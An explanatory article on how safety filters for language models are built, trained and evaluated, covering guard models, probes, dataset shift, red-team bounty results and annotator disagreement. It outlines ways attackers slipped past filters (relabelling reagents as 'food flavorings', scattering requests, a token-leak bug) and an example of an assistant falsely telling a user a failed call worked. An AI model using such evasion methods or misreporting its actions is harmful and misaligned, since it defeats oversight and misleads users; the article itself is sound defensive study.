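# What classifier-based safety filters for language models assume about labelled data and known harms

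## What a safety filter is and what its training takes for granted

A safety filter reads a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks, reroutes or reports what it scores as harmful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run these filters around the models they serve. The filter is separate from the model, so an operator can retrain it often without changing the model. To build one, the operator starts with a policy, the written rules or list of categories that define harm. Staff or other models then label many example texts ("safe", "unsafe" or a harm category), and the operator trains a classifier on these examples to label new texts in the same way.

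The two main kinds of filter are guard models and probes. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to act as a filter. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the prevailing design reads a prompt, and optionally the response, and returns a verdict over a list of hazards. A probe is a much smaller classifier, usually linear, that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) instead of the text. Because the model computes these activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

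Both forms normally learn from labelled examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that supervised safety classifiers assume access to labelled unsafe examples, even though the unsafe cases may change drastically once the system is in use.

### Where the filter sits

An input filter checks the prompt and can block a request before the model generates anything, but it has to classify the request from the prompt alone. An output filter checks the answer, often piece by piece as the model produces it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses both.

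Separate filters can miss answers that are harmful only in light of the question. For example, an attacker can instruct the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer alone looks like it is about cooking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then reads the answer together with it as the answer is generated. The paper also describes a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not block anyone's request, so that stage can be set to flag more exchanges.

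OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how such a system handles a request. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol for help troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment. The model itself may refuse, since OpenAI trained it to decline some such requests. If it starts to answer, a fast topical classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This one does, so it goes to a "safety reasoner", a specially trained model that assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, classifiers that read the model's activations, as probes do, can also pause the stream of text to the user during generation while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful; the stream then resumes or ends. Later, if the same account keeps reaching the risk thresholds, OpenAI may escalate it for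 deeper automated review and sometimes human review, which can lead to restricted access or a ban. OpenAI built on the same stack for the later GPT-6 Astra.

Other operators respond differently to a flag. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a flagged prompt returns an error and a flagged answer stops mid-stream. If the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the results to inform the developer. Anthropic often reroutes flagged requests, so one sent to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 may go to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its classifiers also check the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The training examples for such a filter have to resemble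 web pages and documents as well as chat messages.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most filters produce a score that should be higher for more harmful cases. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores above it. Some products use a few severity levels instead of a continuous score. Azure's text filters grade content as safe, low, medium or high, and Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. An operator can also set the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary traffic the filter may flag. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.

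Suppose people test a filter on 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful) is 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 90 of 135, or about 67%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it falls when harmful cases become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

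Unlike all these numbers, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful case scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUC means that the filter ranks cases well, but it doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. An operator who can tolerate only a tiny false positive rate cares about only the highest-scoring cases, while AUC averages over the whole ranking.

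### What training optimises

Write x for what the filter reads and y for its correct label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. For Cunningham and colleagues x is a whole exchange between user and assistant, and y = 1 marks harmful content that requires refusal. Supervised learning treats each pair (x, y) as a random draw from a probability distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each kind of text occurs together with each label. A loss function ℓ measures how far the filter's output f(x) is from y. The designer would like a filter with a low expected loss over the whole distribution:

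R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore minimises the average loss on a sample of N labelled pairs:

R̂(f) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Different filters use different losses. A flexible model can achieve a low average loss on the training sample by memorising its examples, so developers hold some pairs back and test the model on those.

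The held-out test gives a probabilistic guarantee on how far the measured error rate can be from the true one. Let M be the number of held-out pairs, drawn independently from p(x, y), and count each mistake as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two rates differ by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2M) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 held-out pairs and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points.

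But the "true" error rate here is the error rate on p(x, y), the source of the held-out pairs. If deployed traffic comes from another distribution, the inequality gives no information about the error rate on that traffic, however large M is. Average error can also hide complete failure on a rare kind of input. Suppose that 99% of deployed traffic looks like the test set and 1% consists of a new kind of attack. A filter that misses every one of these attacks has zero recall on them, but its overall error rate is at most one percentage point higher than on the test set.

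### Four assumptions

To trust a filter on the strength of its training and its held-out score, an operator has to take four things for granted.

Training a safety filter assumes that labels exist and are correct. It minimises disagreement with the labels, so if annotators consistently mark a harmless kind of text as unsafe, a well-trained filter will flag it. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with both assumptions in work on filters at IBM. The researchers had almost no labelled data for stigmatising language, so they generated sentences with a language model and labelled them by hand. They then found it hard to settle on the right labels. One generated sentence was "People from other countries do not have the same values as us". Whether it stigmatises anyone depends on who says it to whom, which the sentence alone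 does not reveal.

Training assumes that the examples cover the harms that will occur. A case is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and mix of cases as the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, illustrate the risk of out-of-distribution cases with an assistant that calls software functions on the user's behalf. In the training data, every call succeeds and every such conversation is labelled "safe". In deployment, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A filter that has learned to associate function calls with safety will let the lie through because its training data, though correctly labelled, contained no example of this failure.

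Training a filter assumes that deployed traffic will have the same distribution as the training data. This assumption can fail even when no new harm appears. Achintalwar and colleagues note that people often wrote the training texts for their filters, in styles such as news headlines or social media posts, whereas the filters mostly process text written by a language model. The proportion of harmful text can also differ. A training set might be half harmful so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from, a far higher share than in any ordinary chatbot service's traffic.

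Training a safety filter assumes that what counts as harm stays fixed. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, which studies how to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They let the mix of prompts and the share of attacks change over time but hold p(y | x), the probability of a label given the text, constant. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, since a prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still one in December. The assumption is much stronger for a filter that enforces a company's policy, because companies rewrite their policies.

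Testing on held-out data doesn't check any of these four assumptions, because developers usually create the test set by splitting one dataset, so both parts share the same annotators, missing harms, traffic and policy.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians call any difference between the training distribution and the deployed one dataset shift, and they sort it by the part of p(x, y) that changes. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

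p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y | x) stays the same, so the right answer for each input does not change. For example, a chatbot that has served English speakers launches in Kenya, and a large share of its messages now arrive in Swahili. A request for bomb-making instructions is as harmful in Swahili as in English, but the filter has had little training in recognising it in Swahili.

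In prior shift, the base rate p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a popular video might encourage viewers to try well-known jailbreaks on the chatbot, raising attacks from one message in ten thousand to one in a thousand, while the attacks themselves look the same as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists "label shift" and "target shift" among the other names for prior shift.

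In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct label for the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a bank that suddenly changes its loan policy. A similar shift occurred with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses, updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier. The intended label for a user's question about a lab result changed, even though the wording of the question stayed the same.

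The three kinds of shift differ considerably in how easily an operator can correct for them. *Shift Happens* (2021) derives a formula for prior shift from Bayes' theorem. If a filter's score is a well-calibrated probability and the operator knows the new base rate, the operator can correct the score by multiplying the odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. When the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, the odds shrink by a factor of 11, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.45. Covariate shift has no such general fix, because the training data may contain nothing relevant to the new region. Concept shift is hard to adapt to without new labels, since the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way.

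An operator cannot always tell which kind of shift has happened. The operator sees unlabelled messages, and both covariate shift and prior shift can change their distribution, p(x). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* treats the two as impossible to distinguish from the data alone in its setting. They can also occur together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the usual definition of covariate shift leaves open whether the base rate changes too. Concept shift can be even harder to notice, because the messages may look exactly as they did before.

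### What pretraining adds

Guard models and probes can draw on more than the labelled examples considered so far. A guard model starts as a language model trained on a huge body of text, and a probe reads the activations of such a model. Either may therefore flag a Swahili request for a bomb recipe even if its labelled set contains no Swahili.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out where this help ends in a simple case, logistic regression. The classifier is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the input. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions and never in others; together the directions that do occur form a subspace W. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can move them only within W. If the training loss has a minimum and the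 step size is suitable, the final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W),

where w* depends on the labelled data alone. Pretraining enters through the initial weights. It therefore settles how the classifier behaves in directions that the labelled examples never explored, and has no influence at all in those they did.

This suggests that pretraining helps a safety filter mostly with gaps in coverage. If nearly all the unsafe examples open with a role-play instruction and few of the safe ones do, the instruction becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. The logistic model ends up with the same weight on that shortcut from every starting point. Wrong labels within the covered region also have the same effect whatever the starting point. A fine-tuned guard model is not linear, so the theorem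 gives only an intuition about it, not a guarantee.

A model can know about a subject without knowing that it is forbidden. Feng and colleagues concede that the failures they study are not new relative to the vast pretraining data. But they argue that a guard model learns to tell benign behaviour from malign in post-training, the later stage of training on curated examples, and that pretraining alone is a poor basis for extending that distinction to new settings.

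Some guard models also relax the assumption that the definition of harm is fixed. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, takes its list of hazards as part of the prompt, so an operator can change the list without retraining the model. How well this works depends on how well the model can apply a written category to cases unlike those it was trained on.

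## How the filters are trained

Nearly all safety filters are trained by minimising some form of cross-entropy, a loss that compares the filter's estimated probability of harm with the label. They differ mainly in their input and in when they produce a score. Some score only finished text, while others score an answer as the guarded model generates it.

### Cross-entropy

If p is the probability of harm that the filter estimates for a text and y is the text's label, the cross-entropy loss is

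ℓ(p, y) = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ].

For a text labelled unsafe (y = 1), the loss is about 0.11 if the filter outputs 0.9 and about 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on training.

Suppose the training set contains many texts that the filter cannot tell apart, and annotators marked a share q of them as unsafe. If the filter gives each of these texts the score p, its average loss on them is −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. So a well-trained filter's score estimates how often annotators label such texts unsafe, not how dangerous the texts are. If annotators marked 30% of a certain kind of dark joke as unsafe, the score that minimizes the average loss for such jokes is 0.3.

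### An encoder with a classification head

An encoder is a neural network that turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words before and after it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) builds a filter from an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion. The input starts with the questions the filter should answer and the possible labels for each, such as "safe" and "unsafe" for the prompt, followed by the text to check. A marker precedes each label. After one pass through the encoder, a classification head (here a two-layer network) converts the vector at each marker into a logit s, a score that can take any real value.

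"Safe" and "unsafe" exclude each other, so for that question the filter uses a softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  ℓ = −log p(correct label).

A text can fall into several of the 14 harm categories at once, so each category has its own probability, computed with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and its own cross-entropy loss. Training minimises the sum of these losses. Flagging any harm category changes a final verdict of "safe" to "unsafe". This rule can increase recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either.

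Developers often summarise a filter's performance as an F1 score, which is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). A filter with 90% recall and 67% precision has an F1 of about 0.77. On five sets of test prompts, the small encoder averaged 0.877, compared with 0.894 for the best of the larger guard models, and it processed up to 16 times as many texts per second. The encoder is better suited to finished texts than to answers still being written, because every vector also depends on later words, so it has to reprocess the whole text whenever the answer gets longer.

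### Guard models that write a verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and many later guard models follow its design. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model responds with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the codes of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo falls under "Criminal Planning".

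Training uses the ordinary loss for language models, which is cross-entropy applied to each token of the desired verdict. If c is the prompt and a₁, …, aₘ are the tokens of the verdict, then

ℓ = −Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | c, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for this model, so an operator can use the probability that its first token is "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold for it.

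Inan and colleagues wanted the model to apply whatever list of categories is in its prompt, so they removed random categories from the list that an example did not violate. They also removed all the categories an example did violate and changed its label to "safe". The correct label therefore depends on the list as well as the text. The labelled dataset was small and uneven. Its 13,997 prompts and responses included 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. The researchers held back a quarter of the data for evaluation.

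Later developers used far more data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model that also explains its verdicts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that writes its verdict, as Llama Guard does, but adds a third option, "controversial", for texts on which policies differ. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better-scoring mode depends on the dataset. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest model has an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, it has an F1 of 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode.

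Even with more data and larger models, these filters still miss much harmful content. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the 2025 successor to the original Llama Guard covers 14 hazard categories and reads images as well as text. When it filters English outputs, it has a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages, the averages are 43% and 3%. Meta measured these rates on its own test set, so the misses are unlikely to come from two companies defining harm differently. Meta also warns that judging defamation or false election information can require current facts, which a classifier may not have.

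Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes them slower because each token takes another pass through the model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) proposes a guard that makes a single pass and scores the answer with a small head, arguing that the evidence of harm is usually in the answer itself, so little reasoning is needed. That seems right for plainly worded answers, but less so for answers in a code that the user set up earlier.

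### Scoring unfinished answers

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still generating it, so a filter that waits for the end may act too late. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained an output filter that produces a score after every token. It is a language model with a linear value head, a single layer that turns the model's internal vector at each position into a logit. The training texts, which other models generated from written rules, have one label each. For a text with tokens t₁, …, t_T and label y, the loss is

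L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ ℓ( p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), y ),  with k running from 1 to T.

The sum trains the filter to predict the label of the whole text from each of its prefixes (opening stretches). L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which serves as a regulariser, with weight λ, to discourage overfitting.

In use, the system stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, and it can't take that decision back. What counts is therefore the highest score so far. Training on this maximum from the beginning can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues instead blend the two. With zₖ as the logit at position k, they use

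p = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max σ(zⱼ) over all j ≤ k,

and raise ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A label that is right for a whole exchange can be wrong for most of its tokens, which makes it awkward for decisions about single tokens. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. One goes on to harmful content and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. The filter has to give the shared opening the same score in both cases, and cross-entropy pushes that score towards 0.5, even though the opening contains nothing harmful.

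One solution is to treat the score as a forecast. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) does this deliberately, using a linear head to estimate from each prefix how risky the response will be. Such a filter can stop a response before the harm appears, but it may also cut off one that would have stayed harmless.

Another way is to work out where the harm begins. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, the Qwen team had several language models write continuations, which the verdict-writing version of Qwen3Guard then judged. If it marked at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, a separate model judged the prefix alone, because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Tokens before the first one that failed both tests were labelled safe, and the rest took the label of the whole answer.

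The streaming version of Qwen3Guard learns from these token labels and flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that its F1 is on average about 0.02 lower than that of the version that reads the whole text. The report also describes a test on 813 answers in which people had marked the earliest unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flag fell within that sentence. The token labels come partly from another guard model, so any systematic error in that model can pass into the streaming filter.

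Labelling larger units is simpler. *SentGuard* (2026) labels the text up to the end of each sentence. The filter then checks one sentence while the guarded model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

### Linear probes

At each token position t, a linear probe takes the guarded model's activations, written as a vector ψₜ, and computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,  pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

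They trained their own probe on labels for whole exchanges and changed the loss to cope with harmless openings. First, they average the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), where the last index is t − M + 1.

This prevents one odd token from triggering a flag. Then they weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

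L = Σₜ αₜ · ℓ( σ(z̄ₜ), y ),  αₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ).

The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large τ spreads the weight nearly evenly across all positions.

For example, suppose an exchange has only three positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores at the start add little to the loss, which is 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 2.7, and training would push the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. The weighting thus keeps the loss small when early scores in a harmful exchange are low, but makes it large for a confident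 false alarm, which in deployment would cut off a harmless answer.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding window. Each update combines the previous average with the newest logit, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No classifier had been trained on exchanges from these people. With all filters set to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. More got past probes that read fewer layers or lacked the smoothing or the weighting. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text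 classifiers did. It was still a considerable advance on the linear probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and it may fail if those activations change.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a more elaborate filter of this kind. It learns how much weight to give each layer at each token, and some versions keep a memory of earlier tokens. The team labels segments of a text and computes the loss only near the end of each segment. On general safety benchmarks, memory raised the average F1 by 0.003 to 0.065. But on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the version without memory did best on the newer of the two main test models, with 0.83 against 0.79 and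 0.77 for the others. The filter adds 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. Of the unsafe answers it caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. Some of these early flags may reflect the request more than the answer, because the activations contain information about both.

### Why Anthropic replaced separate filters

Separate input and output filters can miss disguised answers, like the one about "food flavorings". In Anthropic's 2025 system, attackers could also get past the input filter by scattering a request across harmless-looking material. But such tricks made the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the large difference between the two attacks worrying, since it suggests that attackers could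 develop disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

The exchange classifier also helps against scattered requests, because they often become recognisable once the model starts to piece them together in its answer. The researchers let their existing input classifier read the answer as well, rather than training a new one. Because this classifier was larger than the old output filter, filtering took 50% more compute.

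A two-stage cascade then reduced the compute needed. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it for screening. Compared with the single exchange classifier, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, and updating the main classifier contributed a factor of 3 of that.

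A cascade can block only what its screening stage passes on. If screening catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the main classifier flags 95% of those, overall recall is about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues set the screening threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, but new kinds of attack may score lower.

Screening accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the production version uses a linear probe for that stage. In December 2025, the researchers ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For exchanges that reach the text classifier, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings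 of jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. The production version uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that running it adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

### Red-team results

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, up to $35,000 for a successful attack. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Language models graded the answers.

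| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Production version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but attackers learn from earlier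 attempts. The tests also differed in that the separate filters guarded a different model from the exchange classifier, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade.

Attack times give a less consistent picture. Four attacks got the model with separate filters to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. No attack from the bounty programme got the model protected by the cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for this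 version, which are strategies that work on most questions in a domain. The rate per 1,000 queries therefore reflects the success of typical bounty hunters more than that of the most capable attackers.

Red-teamers tested the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

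Some filter failures are unrelated to how well the classifier was trained. During red-teaming of the 2025 system, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output filter had flagged the answer.

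## Where the labels come from and how wrong they are

A safety filter's labels can come from human annotators, another language model acting as a judge, or the instructions a model followed when writing a synthetic example. Live traffic also provides texts, but someone still has to label them. Large datasets often mix these sources.

### Human annotators

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used Peking University dataset of questions and chatbot answers. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the pairs, judging each question together with its answer against 14 categories of harm. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the first version, which has 30,207 pairs, each pair had one annotator. In the larger version, each pair received 3.34 annotations on average, and annotators agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh,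 Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports about 74% agreement for an NVIDIA dataset of 34,248 samples. Twelve annotators worked on that dataset, with at least three annotations per item, and auditors checked 10–15% of every batch.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because people who guess also agree fairly often. About 55% of the labels in the larger version of BeaverTails are "unsafe", so two people who chose labels at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If the 82% is the share of annotator pairs that agree, it is about 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

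An agreement rate also leaves open how many labels are wrong. Suppose first that every item has a clear answer, but each annotator slips on a share e of the items, independently of the others. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them slips, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 0.10.

A majority vote of three annotators is wrong only if at least two make a mistake, which happens on 3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 3% of items. If annotators never make mistakes, but opinion is evenly split on 36% of items and unanimous on the rest, two annotators again disagree on 18% of items. Voting does not help in this case, because the majority on a contested item depends on who is on the panel. A new panel would reverse half of the contested labels, or 18% of the dataset.

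DICES, a dataset from Google, suggests that many items really are contested. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but the other 104 still disagreed a great deal. The raters' majority label also differed from the label Google's safety experts chose on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the raters "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A filter trained on the raters' majority labels would therefore let through many conversations that the experts would block. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are probably closer to the intended policy, though not necessarily to what users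 consider harmful.

### Careless errors and real disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement in DICES. They fitted a set of simple rules to each rater's labels. Each rule is a combination of features, such as the user making a false claim and the chatbot changing the subject, and a conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

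Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions and quality checks can fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert labels count such replies as safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so someone has to decide what the policy should be before better quality control can help.

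A third group of differences may reflect values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age causes the difference. With only 350 conversations, some of their group rules may rest on a few cases. They concede that unclear wording is hard to separate from differences in values, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

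Experts do not necessarily agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored AI safety tests in mental health. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was −0.203 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, so the experts agreed less than they would have by chance. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and the paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks. Averaging such scores may produce a label that reflects none of the experts' views.

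Most datasets reduce several annotators' opinions to one label by majority vote, which discards information about disagreement that a filter could use. If 55% of annotators consider a certain kind of joke unsafe, a filter trained on all their individual labels will score such jokes at about 0.55, whereas one trained only on majority labels from large panels will score them at nearly 1.

Another option is to give disputed cases a label of their own. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators mark ambiguous items as "Needs Caution", and an operator can later decide whether to block these. Achintalwar and colleagues at IBM instead let their detector for implicit hate return both labels when a text was compatible with both. Its F1 was 3% higher on the texts where it returned a single label. Someone still has to decide what to do with the texts that received both.

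### Texts from live traffic

Users' messages resemble future traffic more closely than texts from public datasets do, but few of them are harmful, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend most of their time on harmless messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2022, when it was building its moderation filter.

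The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the filter. It then chose some texts for labelling at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain. Finally, it weighted groups of texts with the same metadata by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another received only 10 times the weight. This made the selection more varied.

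To test the method, Markov and colleagues repeatedly scored 500,000 texts and chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. About 40% of the chosen texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. The share of hateful texts with threats or calls for violence rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from less than one example to about 13 in a batch of 2,000.

This kind of selection mostly finds harmful texts that the current filter already scores as possibly harmful. If the filter scores a harmful text as clearly safe, the text can enter the training set only through the random part of the selection, where such texts are as rare as they are in the traffic. Increasing the random part would find more of them, but it would take a lot of annotators' time.

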